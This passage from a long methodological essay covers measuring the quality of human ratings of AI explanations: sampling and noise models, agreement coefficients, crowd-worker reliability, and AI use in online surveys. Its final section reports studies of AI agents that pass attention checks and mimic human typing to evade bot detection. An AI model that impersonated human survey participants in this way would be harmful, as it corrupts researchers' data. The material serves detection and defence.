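The researcher standardises a number by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A label scores well if its concept tends to be present when the activation is high and absent when the activation is low.

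Checking all 50,000 photographs in the collection for a single label would cost about $600, and a study of a few thousand neurons could cost close to $1 million. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless. If one photograph in a thousand shows the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it.

Importance sampling solves this by choosing informative inputs more often and giving them less weight in the result. For the unit that activates only on poodles, a sample of ten poodles and ten other dogs made the label "dog" look 50% precise instead of 20%. Poodles are 2.5 times as common in that sample as among all dogs, so each poodle should count as 0.4, and each of the other dogs as 1.6. The weighted precision is then 4/(4 + 16), the correct 20%.

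In theory, the best way to estimate the correlation is to choose each photograph with a probability proportional to the absolute value of its product in the formula. But that product depends on whether the concept is present, which the raters are supposed to determine. The team therefore used SigLIP, an AI model that matches images with text, to estimate whether the concept was present. They gave these estimates 80% of the weight in choosing photographs and gave random sampling the other 20%. The random portion ensures that no photograph counts more than five times as much as it would in a fully random sample.

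Bad guesses make the result less precise, but the weights keep them from biasing it. The team simulated studies with 180 photographs per neuron. Importance sampling cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts that SigLIP could barely recognise, the error was 27% with either method.

The team combined the ratings using Bayes' rule, with an error rate of 23% and, in one version, a 5% chance that the concept was present. They used the resulting probability as the photograph's label instead of rounding it to yes or no. If a unit activated equally on the 50 dog photographs in the first example and on no others, the label "dog" would be perfect and its correlation should be 1. With three raters who are each wrong 23% of the time, majority votes would give a correlation of .42, the average vote .44, and the Bayesian probabilities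 .58, which is still far below 1.

In another version, SigLIP estimated the chance that the concept was present in each photograph before raters voted. If two of three raters voted yes, the chance became 77% when SigLIP's estimate was 50%, but only 3% when its estimate was 1%. SigLIP's estimate therefore affects the label as well as the choice of photographs.

*Beyond Top Activations* validated its method on ten neurons of an image classifier, with 600 photographs per neuron and nine crowd workers per photograph. The researchers compared the results with those obtained from the photographs' existing labels in ImageNet, a large image collection. They also ran simulations in which they made 23% of the answers wrong. The paper reports that importance sampling reduced the number of photographs needed about 13-fold and Bayesian aggregation reduced the number of ratings per photograph about threefold.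 Together they cut the cost about 40-fold.

The team tried a more realistic noise model that gave each combination of photograph and concept its own error rate, but the results were slightly worse than with one rate for everything. The team suggests that even nine ratings may be too few to estimate how difficult a photograph is.

The main study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Three workers judged each of 180 photographs for every label. The study cost $2,160, compared with the team's estimate of about $90,000 for the usual approach. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of about .2, so its labels accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in activation. Raters' mistakes can't fully explain this low correlation, because the same method scored only .24 and .30 when SigLIP replaced the raters. Two methods that use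 large language models did no better than simpler ones. The team thinks these two methods relied too much on strongly activating photographs and produced overly specific labels.

Linear Explanations may also have had an advantage because it used SigLIP to choose its labels. When the team started from the same 5% chance for every photograph, the method still came first for both classifiers, but its correlations fell to .13 and .10, and its lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically significant. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the scores, and the size of the lead is uncertain.

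The crowd workers often disagreed. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .19 for one classifier and .27 for the other. On the ten validation neurons, it was .40 for the workers and .77 for three of the researchers. The workers earned five cents for every 15 photographs, which took about 15 seconds, so some were probably careless. With more careful raters, the noise model would have fewer mistakes to correct.

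### Mistakes that everyone makes

All these noise models assume that raters make mistakes independently, apart from effects the model explicitly includes, such as item difficulty. But raters who judge explanations by how well written they are will make the same mistakes.

Suppose nine people judge 50 true and 50 false explanations. Each person is right 90% of the time, except on 20 false explanations that read so well that each person accepts them 90% of the time. Their answers would follow the same pattern if 70 explanations were true, 30 were false, and everyone was right 90% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model would therefore fit the data perfectly but give nearly all of the 20 misleading explanations a high probability of being true, and adding raters would push that probability higher. The model would also estimate the raters' accuracy at 90%, when it is really 74%.

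Shared mistakes also occur in simpler tasks. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names in a text. But noise models are much safer when raters judge whether a photograph shows a dog than when they judge whether an explanation is accurate, because they can check the photograph by looking at it.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) measures shared mistakes with an error correlation. Among items with the same true category, each rater scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong. The researcher subtracts each rater's average score, multiplies the results for two raters on each item, and averages the products over the items. If two people each accept 30% of false explanations independently, they will both accept 9% of them, and the error correlation is 0. If they always accept the same ones, the error correlation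 is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21.

Calculating this requires the right answers, but the paper also tests an indirect check. With four raters, a researcher can estimate their accuracy from each group of three and see whether the estimates agree. In the paper's experiments, which used computer classifiers, the estimates agreed when the error correlations were small and disagreed when they were large. This check could reveal that two raters share a misunderstanding, but not the problem with the 20 misleading explanations, because everyone's answers fit a model with independent mistakes.

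Researchers can detect a bias that all raters share by including explanations they know to be true or false. GLAD and MACE both let researchers fix the right answers for these items. If raters accept 90% of the well-written explanations known to be false, the bias is obvious. Researchers need separate error rates for well-written and clumsy explanations, since a single rate would average the two. The known items also have to be as misleading as the rest. If they are all obviously false, raters could judge 90% of them correctly and the bias would go undetected.

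### Disagreement that isn't error

Noise models usually assume that each item has one right answer. *OpinionRank* (2021), a paper on combining unreliable labels, points out that people with different expertise can give different labels that are each correct from their own perspective. Suppose ten raters mark which photographs show dogs, and six of them count wolves as dogs. The Dawid–Skene model will probably label the wolves as dogs and estimate that the other four raters miss many dogs. It will give those four less weight on other photographs too, even though they may be the more careful raters.

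A researcher can distinguish mistakes from differences in interpretation by showing raters some photographs twice. Someone who pressed the wrong button will probably give a different answer the second time, while someone who doesn't count wolves as dogs will give the same one. If the raters fall into two consistent groups, the researcher can score the label under both interpretations. A large difference between the two scores means the label is too vague.

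Sometimes raters disagree because the label makes no sense. In the study by Oikarinen and colleagues, one method labelled some neurons "Undetermined Selectivity", and nobody can say whether a photograph shows that. A noise model will treat the resulting disagreement as rater error. Even the 23% error rate probably includes some reasonable answers, because every difference from the ImageNet labels counts as a mistake, and some of those labels are wrong.

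Questions about clarity or satisfaction may have no single right answer. A loan officer may find an explanation clear when an applicant finds it confusing. If applicants generally give lower scores, the many-facet Rasch model will treat them as severe raters and adjust their scores upwards, which removes the difference that a designer needs to know about. It is better to report the two groups' scores separately.

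## How much should raters agree, and what does agreement prove?

Researchers usually report how closely their raters agreed. High agreement suggests that the ratings are reliable, but not that they are correct. Even reliability is hard to judge from a single figure, since the same set of answers can score .17 on one measure of agreement and .82 on another.

### The main coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Two people who guess will also agree some of the time, so most measures for yes/no answers and other categories subtract an estimate of chance agreement:

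coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. If one rater calls 80% of explanations good and the other 60%, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. Fleiss's kappa is for three or more raters and counts the pairs of raters who agree. If four of five raters call an explanation good, six of the ten pairs agree. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item.

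Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to the Cronbach's alpha that researchers report for questionnaires, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha lets the researcher decide how much each disagreement counts. On a seven-point scale, researchers often square the difference between two ratings, so a 5 and a 6 count as a disagreement of 1, while a 2 and a 6 count as 16. Alpha can also be calculated when ratings are missing, so it suits studies where each rater sees only some of the items.

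Giving partial credit for near misses can change measured agreement a lot. In *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), eight students sorted 120 sentences into four levels of plausibility. Average kappa between pairs of students was .53 when every difference counted as full disagreement, and .81 when neighbouring levels earned partial credit.

For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items:

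ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

This version measures absolute agreement. Leaving out the variance between raters makes it measure consistency instead. If one rater scores five explanations 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and another scores each of them one point lower, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is .83. Consistency is enough if every rater scores every explanation and only the ranking matters. If different people score different explanations, differences in leniency affect the ranking and have to count as error. Researchers usually write ICC(2,1) for absolute agreement and ICC(3,1) for consistency. ICC(1,1) is for studies in which each explanation has its own set of raters.

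Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001, uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently.

| Coefficient | Suitable data | Raters | How it treats chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two at a time | Ignores it |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories | Two | Each rater answers at random, at that rater's own rates |
| Fleiss's kappa | Categories | Three or more | All raters answer at random, at the same pooled rates |
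| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers | Two or more, with gaps | Pairs up all the ratings at random |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories (AC2 for ordered ones) | Two or more, with gaps | Raters guess on some items only |
| Intraclass correlation | Numbers | Two or more | Divides up variance instead |

### When nearly every explanation is good

Suppose two raters judge 200 explanations and agree on 170 of them, or 85%. The coefficients depend on how often the raters say "good":

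| | Each calls half good | Each calls 90% good |
|---|---|---|
| Both say good | 85 | 165 |
| Both say bad | 85 | 5 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | .70 | .17 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 50% | 18% |
| AC1 | .70 | .82 |

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement follows from an assumed model of how raters would behave. In kappa's model, both raters answer every item at random while keeping their usual rates, so they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of items. In AC1's model, raters flip a fair coin on some items and are certain about the rest. Gwet estimates the share of coin flips as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "good" answers. Half of the flips produce agreement, so chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), or 18%.

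Neither model describes real raters well. People who read the explanations don't answer at random on every item, and an even split in their answers doesn't mean they are guessing. If half the explanations are false and both raters judge every one correctly, AC1's model still treats every answer as a random guess.

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) shows that AC1 can be misleadingly high when raters agree only by chance. Two raters who each call 90% of items "good" at random, without reading them, will agree on about 82% of items. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is .78. Even if they disagree as often as their 90% rates allow, AC1 is still .76, while kappa is −.11.

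Kappa's low value in the example is informative, because the second rater agreed on only five of the 20 explanations that the first called bad. But it doesn't mean that the raters are unskilled. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes a reply to Gwet's criticism of kappa. The reply is that it's hard for any measure to be reliable when the things it measures are nearly all alike. Suppose two raters each judge 90% of explanations correctly and make their mistakes independently. If half the explanations are good, kappa is .64. If 95% are good, kappa falls to .25 and AC1 rises from .64 to .76, even though the raters' skill hasn't changed.

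Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested the coefficients on a task with known answers. More than 300 people judged which bar on a screen was longest, and the researchers combined their answers into 384 sessions of 100 items with two raters each. Percent agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 explained 72% and kappa 31%. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement averaged 57%, when the real figure was 13%. This is good evidence against kappa's model of guessing, but the comparison favours percent agreement because the researchers defined true reliability as observed agreement minus lucky agreement. That definition doesn't reflect whether raters can pick out rare cases.

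Rare answers also make kappa unstable. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators looked for signs of cognitive biases in 50 news articles. For the bandwagon effect, one marked three articles and the other four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, but they had only one marked article in common, and kappa was .23. If they had shared one more, it would have been .54. (AC1 would have been .89 and .93.)

A researcher who chooses the items can avoid most of this problem by making about half of the explanations false. Otherwise, readers need to see how often each rater gave each answer.

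### One rater or the average of several

Most studies analyse average ratings, which are more reliable than the ratings of any one person. If two raters' scores correlate *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = .33, about a third of the variance in one rater's scores comes from differences between explanations, and two thirds is noise. Averaging three raters cuts the noise variance to a third, which gives a reliability of .60. Averaging ten gives .83. The formula assumes the added raters are as good as the first and that their errors are independent.

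In *Better Together*, raters scored written intelligence analyses, and the reliability of their average score rose with the number of raters almost exactly as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The average of two raters' scores had an ICC of .50, which implies about .33 for one rater. From this, the formula predicts .60 for three raters and .88 for fifteen, and the observed values were .61 and .90.

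Agreement on the same data can therefore look poor or respectable, depending on whether the ICC is for one rater or for the average of several. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions* reports both for three raters who scored AI answers to questions about back surgery. For medical accuracy, the ICC was .25 for one rater and .50 for the average of three (95% confidence interval .30 to .65). For relevance, the figures were .15 and .35. Because agreement on relevance was low, the researchers treated differences between AI models on that measure as provisional.

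A researcher who analyses ratings averaged across raters should report the reliability of the average and the number of raters. Someone who plans to have one person score each explanation needs the reliability of a single rater's scores.

### Raters, inputs and methods

The Spearman–Brown formula deals only with the number of raters. But a study that compares explanation methods also uses a sample of inputs, and a method may do well on those inputs by chance. Generalizability theory splits the variance in scores among sources such as raters and inputs, then predicts how reliable the scores would be under other designs.

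Suppose every rater scores every method on every input. The reliability of the methods' ranking is

V(method) / [V(method) + V(method × rater)/*n*ᵣ + V(method × input)/*n*ᵢ + V(rest)/(*n*ᵣ*n*ᵢ)]

Here V stands for variance, *n*ᵣ is the number of raters and *n*ᵢ the number of inputs. V(method × rater) is large if raters favour different methods, and V(method × input) is large if different methods do well on different inputs. If a pilot study puts the four variances at 0.10, 0.06, 0.40 and 0.84, the formula gives:

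| Raters | Inputs | Scores per method | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | .52 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | .54 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | .71 |

Using more inputs and fewer raters helps a lot without requiring more ratings, while doubling the number of raters barely helps. You can't learn this from how much the raters agree.

To test whether a method reaches a fixed standard, such as an average of 5 out of 7, researchers must also account for differences in raters' leniency and in how easy the inputs are. Researchers who only want to rank methods can ignore these differences, because they raise or lower every method's score equally.

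Essay researchers use generalizability theory to separate how much scores vary with the writer, the task and the rater. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does this separately for human and AI raters. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) splits the variation in AI ratings of patients into 31 effects, including the choice of model, prompt template and answer format. With only one rating for each combination of factors, the interaction among all the factors can't be told apart from random error. Having raters score some items twice solves this.

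### Why agreement doesn't show validity

When raters agree on a difference between explanations, the reliability formulas treat that difference as real. If all the raters reward length, they will agree that long explanations are better, and the formulas will count this shared bias as reliable measurement.

Suppose one rater's scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.05 comes from the explanations' accuracy, 0.28 from their length and 0.67 from random error. If length and accuracy are unrelated, two raters correlate .33, as before:

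| Raters averaged | Reliability | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33 | .22 | .53 |
| 3 | .60 | .30 | .71 |
| 10 | .83 | .35 | .84 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .39 | .92 |

With ten raters, the study looks highly reliable, but it mostly measures the length of the explanations. This is plausible, since ratings in the forecasting tournament followed length far more closely than accuracy.

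The instructions can also make raters agree on the wrong thing. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters who judge students' engagement by whether they raise their hands. The raters will agree almost perfectly but miss every student who is quietly engaged. Similarly, raters told to score explanations by counting technical terms would agree closely.

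AI judges can share a bias too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 AI models whether answers to questions about images were correct. Adding a plausible explanation made 12 of the 14 more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. On average, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. The researchers found the shift toward acceptance because they knew the right answers, and comparing the judges only with one another would not have revealed it.

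Better judgment can reduce agreement. If five raters all accept a false explanation, every pair agrees. If two of them learn to check it and reject it, only four of the ten pairs agree, although more of the ratings are correct.

Low reliability limits validity. In theory, a score can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, so scores from a single rater with a reliability of .33 can't correlate with anything above .57. When items have known answers, agreement is useful mainly for finding out why raters got some of them wrong.

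### Why raters disagree

Average agreement rarely shows what went wrong. It is better to start by comparing raters in pairs and looking at how often each one says yes.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether posts contained stigma fell to 39% in a round that introduced a new annotator. The new annotator saw stigma in 67% of the posts, compared with 30% and 25% for the other two, and agreed poorly with both. The obvious remedy is to give that annotator more training, with examples of borderline posts, since rewriting the whole task would probably waste time.

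Raters can also rank items in the same order but use different thresholds. In *BAIT*, one annotator marked negativity bias in 24 of the 50 articles and the other in 11, and kappa was .47. That is the highest kappa possible with these counts, so the stricter annotator's 11 articles must all have been among the other's 24. The two would probably agree much better if they ranked the articles or settled on a common threshold.

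Raters sometimes disagree because the question leaves out information they need. Baghel and colleagues asked students which professions would look alike in a photograph, but showed them only text. Kappa was .41. The researchers concluded that each student had imagined the professions differently, and they recommend showing real photographs. A study has the same fault if it asks raters whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour without showing them any of that behaviour.

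Clearer wording doesn't always help. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), people rated the bias of news articles on a six-point scale after reading one of several definitions. Krippendorff's alpha was .35 with shorter definitions and .40 with longer ones. People may see bias differently, in which case reporting the spread of their ratings is more honest than pushing for a consensus.

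Carelessness is easier to spot when people who take more care answer the same questions. In the study of neuron labels, the researchers agreed with one another far more than the crowd workers did, which suggests that most of the workers' disagreement didn't come from ambiguous photographs.

### Why fixed cut-offs mislead

Many papers translate coefficients into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

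| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | Poor |
| Up to .20 | Slight |
| .21 to .40 | Fair |
| .41 to .60 | Moderate |
| .61 to .80 | Substantial |
| .81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary. They also intended the bands for kappa. The raters who agreed on 85% of explanations and called 90% of them good would have "slight" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke therefore reject using these labels for AC1.

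*RupeeBias* (2026) makes a similar mistake with another coefficient. Its validators approved nearly all the translations, and the researchers left out kappa because it would have been misleadingly low. They instead reported a coefficient that depends only on percent agreement and the number of categories, and called the results "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Kappa would indeed have been hard to interpret, but the label is misleading because there were few bad translations to test whether the validators could recognise one.

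Cut-offs also tempt researchers to raise the agreement score without improving the ratings. Thomas and colleagues criticise papers that report that raters discussed disagreements until kappa reached .80 but don't explain how they settled them. Researchers can also raise the score by dropping difficult items. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier study that calculated kappa only on sentences where most annotators agreed. The 2026 paper calculated alpha on all its data and got values from .68 to above .8.

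How much agreement is enough depends on how the researcher will use the ratings. A single-rater correlation of .33 may be adequate for comparing averages of ten people's ratings, but it is far too low if one person's answer decides whether an explanation is acceptable.

### What a paper should report

The human check in Cai and colleagues' study shows both good and poor practice. Four people independently rated 60 items without knowing which kind of explanation they were reading. Their agreement was .88 (AC1) on whether the question was clear and .85 (AC1) on whether the reference answer was correct. It was .70 (AC2) on how readable the explanation was and .50 (AC2) on whether it read as reasoning for the answer. Cai and colleagues reported the number of raters and items, and explained that they chose AC1 because nearly all the ratings of question clarity and answer correctness were the same.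 They used the explanation ratings only as evidence of readability and coherence, which people can judge from the text.

But they reported these figures without percent agreement, kappa, alpha or confidence intervals. Four raters who each said yes to a random 94% of the items would also have an AC1 of about .88. Percent agreement and each rater's share of yes answers would have let readers judge whether the raters agreed more than they would by chance.

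A paper should therefore give those two figures together with a named coefficient and its confidence interval. It should state whether the coefficient describes the reliability of one rater or of the raters' average, who rated which items, and what training the raters had. The calculation should cover every item and use the ratings given before any discussion. Publishing the individual ratings would let readers calculate other coefficients.

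If some explanations are known to be false, the paper should also report how many raters accepted them.

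## Can crowd workers still be relied on, and can AI models replace them?

Agreement between raters means little if some of them don't read the items, or if several get their answers from the same chatbot. Both can happen with crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, and many of the studies described so far relied on them. For years researchers found these workers mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Much of the evidence about bad crowd data comes from Mechanical Turk. That evidence still matters for reading older studies, but it is a poor guide to data from Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers.

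### Carelessness and haste

A worker who clicks at random adds noise. Suppose a share *q* of raters guess between two options and the rest answer correctly with probability *p*. The study will then report

share of correct answers = (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*/2

If attentive people score 80% with one explanation and 70% with another, and one rater in five guesses, the measured averages will be 74% and 66%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better explanation still comes first. Rating scales are more vulnerable because a hurried worker may agree with every statement instead of clicking at random, which raises every score.

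Researchers look for such workers with attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", and with catch trials, items with an obvious answer. Half of all guessers pass a single catch trial with two options. If a study uses five of these trials and excludes anyone who misses more than one, a guesser passes with probability (1 + 5)/2⁵, or 19%. With ten trials and the same rule, 1% of guessers pass, while a careful person who has a 3% chance of missing each trial passes 97% of the time.

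Experienced workers may learn to recognise the standard attention checks. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports that Mechanical Turk workers did fairly well on common attention checks, but most failed an infrequency test, which typically contains a statement that almost nobody could truthfully agree with. A catch trial that looks like the rest of the study, such as an explanation that plainly belongs to a different input, is harder to recognise as a check.

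Repeat participation is a related problem. *Testing the testing effect on prolific* lists it among the common concerns about crowdsourcing, because people who have seen similar experiments are less naive. Someone who learned in an earlier study that half the explanations were false will read the next set differently. Zimmermann and colleagues discarded 10,570 responses for repeat participation alone.

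Some precautions work less well than they seem to. *Style Over Substance* (2023) made workers wait 20 seconds before they could choose between two texts, which removes the reward for rushing but doesn't make anyone read. It also accepted only workers who had completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. Such records mean little because, as *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains, academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes, so careless workers keep a clean record too. Workers can also buy a record. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation in which the researcher Litman found people trading Mechanical Turk identities on Facebook. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke too little English to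 judge a written explanation, though they could perhaps choose between two photographs.

Data quality depends heavily on the platform. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, compared five sources of participants. People from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than those from Mechanical Turk, Qualtrics or a student pool to pass attention checks, follow instructions and work slowly enough to read the items. Prolific cost $1.90 per good respondent.

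### Crowd workers and experts

Attentive raters can still judge the wrong thing. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate computer-written text, cites evidence that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content. It also cites a recommendation to have experts judge usefulness and repetition, which crowd workers find very hard to assess.

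*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with English teachers as judges of short stories. When they rated human and AI stories in separate batches, the teachers clearly preferred the human stories, but the workers' scores showed no such preference. The paper also examined 45 papers on open-ended text generation and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their crowd tasks, so readers can't tell how much the same problem affected those studies.

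In a follow-up, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), three other teachers rated 200 stories by humans and 200 by GPT-2 in random order. They clearly preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, so a rater who went mainly by grammar would have missed most of the difference.

These results apply only partly to explanations of AI. A teacher can see the whole story on the page, but even an expert can't tell what a model computed by reading an explanation, however closely. Experts are worth their cost when an item requires subject knowledge, such as a label that describes medical texts.

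### How many participants use AI?

A participant may ask a chatbot about one question or hand the whole study to an AI agent, a program that reads the pages, clicks and types by itself. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes these as two ends of a continuum.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. The researchers recorded every copy and paste. They suspected someone of using AI if that person either copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from outside the survey, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, these criteria flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure comes from four people out of 50, so the true rate could easily be from 3% to 19%. On Mechanical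 Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests some of them worked as a group. The researchers found no sign of AI agents, which few people could use at the time.

A much larger study found a lower rate on Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to their 712,930 submissions, which came from more than 127,000 studies. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. About two thirds of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT and three quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month. It could also be lower, because the study included only people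 who used ChatGPT every week, who probably rely on it more than the average worker.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents on seven survey platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Their five best tests included analyzing typing patterns and hiding instructions in transparent text that only a machine should notice. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. If every agent fails and real people fail at the in-person rate, the share of agents on Prolific is (6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or 3.7%. But the difference between the Prolific and in-person rates was not statistically significant, so the real share may be close to zero.

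| Study | What the researchers counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI | 8% | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | not studied |

Many researchers believe they have seen AI-written answers in their own data. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they attributed to AI, and 28 of the 44 counted unusually fast completion among the signs. But speed may well be the wrong sign of AI use, and it is better evidence of carelessness. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and everyone else about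 six, although the difference wasn't significant.

### What AI agents can do

Attention checks no longer show that a person is present. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It typed one key at a time, made plausible typos and answered reversed statements consistently, so including such statements in a questionnaire wouldn't expose it either. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, used three small open models that run on an ordinary graphics card. Their agents passed the text and image attention checks in all 600 runs, partly because a web page's code lists each question and its possible answers, so the agent doesn't have to work out the layout.

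These experiments show what agents can do but don't measure how often people use them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others have overstated the danger. One of the paper's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that found probable AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and in about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood reasonably objects that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool, but Sehgal and colleagues, who didn't use the tool, reached a similarly low figure for ChatGPT use.

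Cost may not limit the use of agents for long. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents, three of which ran on a local computer for the price of electricity. Evading good tests is still expensive, though. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. The tests never caught it, but it took 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

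### From free text to clicks

Most of the alarming figures come from surveys that asked people to write. People who rate explanations usually click on an answer, which is often quicker than asking a chatbot. But AI use isn't limited to writing. Sehgal and colleagues found choices, ratings or exact answers in 52.6% of the submissions with AI help, or about one in 200 of all submissions. They don't report the rate for click-only studies. AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so people could be more tempted to use it when they spend an hour reading explanations than when they answer a short poll.

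People who use AI to write their answers may not use it when they only have to click. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. Three leading chatbots all got it right, so these people probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the choices without much thought. In a study with only clicks, they would be ordinary careless raters, and catch trials should find many of them.

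AI agents are harder to detect when raters only click. Rilla and colleagues compared their agents with 3,242 people and found that written answers distinguished agents from people far better than ratings or response times did. Checks for pasted text also don't work if raters never have to type. Researchers can recover some of this evidence by adding a short written question, such as why the rater chose one of the explanations.

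Text items are probably the most vulnerable to chatbot use, since a rater can paste the explanation and the question into a chatbot together. Nine small photographs take more effort to copy. Suppose people accept half of the false explanations in a study and a popular chatbot accepts 70%. If 5% of raters use the chatbot, the measured rate will be 51%, which is a harmless error. If 40% use it, the rate will be 58%, and adding more raters from the same source won't correct it.

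### Defences and their costs

Asking people not to use AI takes little effort. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, though with 50 people per group the drop could be due to chance. They later gave the same request to commercial AI agents. Claude refused to fill in the survey in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity completed it in only seven.

Blocking copy and paste backfired on Mechanical Turk. In that version of the survey, 29% of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and others seem to have disabled the blocking code. Hidden instructions also miss some AI agents. In Rilla and colleagues' tests, one such instruction caught all five agents built on an open framework but none of the four commercial agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports better results for a video question, citing a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents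 but only 17% of agents passed.

Every test also flags some real people. Zhang and colleagues dropped certain tests because more than 16% of their in-person participants failed them. Even with the five best tests, going by the figures above, nearly two in five of the participants flagged on Prolific would be real people.

Excluding people after they have seen the explanations can create a false difference between conditions. Suppose 100 people see short explanations and another 100 see long ones. In each group, half are careful and predict the model correctly 80% of the time, and half are in a hurry and score 60%, so both groups average 70%. The study ends with an attention check that asks what the explanation contained. All the careful people pass. Of the 50 hurried people in each group, 45 pass after short explanations but only 25 after long ones. If the researcher excludes everyone who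 failed, the average rises to 70.5% for short explanations and 73.3% for long ones, only because more hurried people were excluded from the long-explanation group. Running the check before anyone sees an explanation avoids this, because both groups then lose the same kinds of people.

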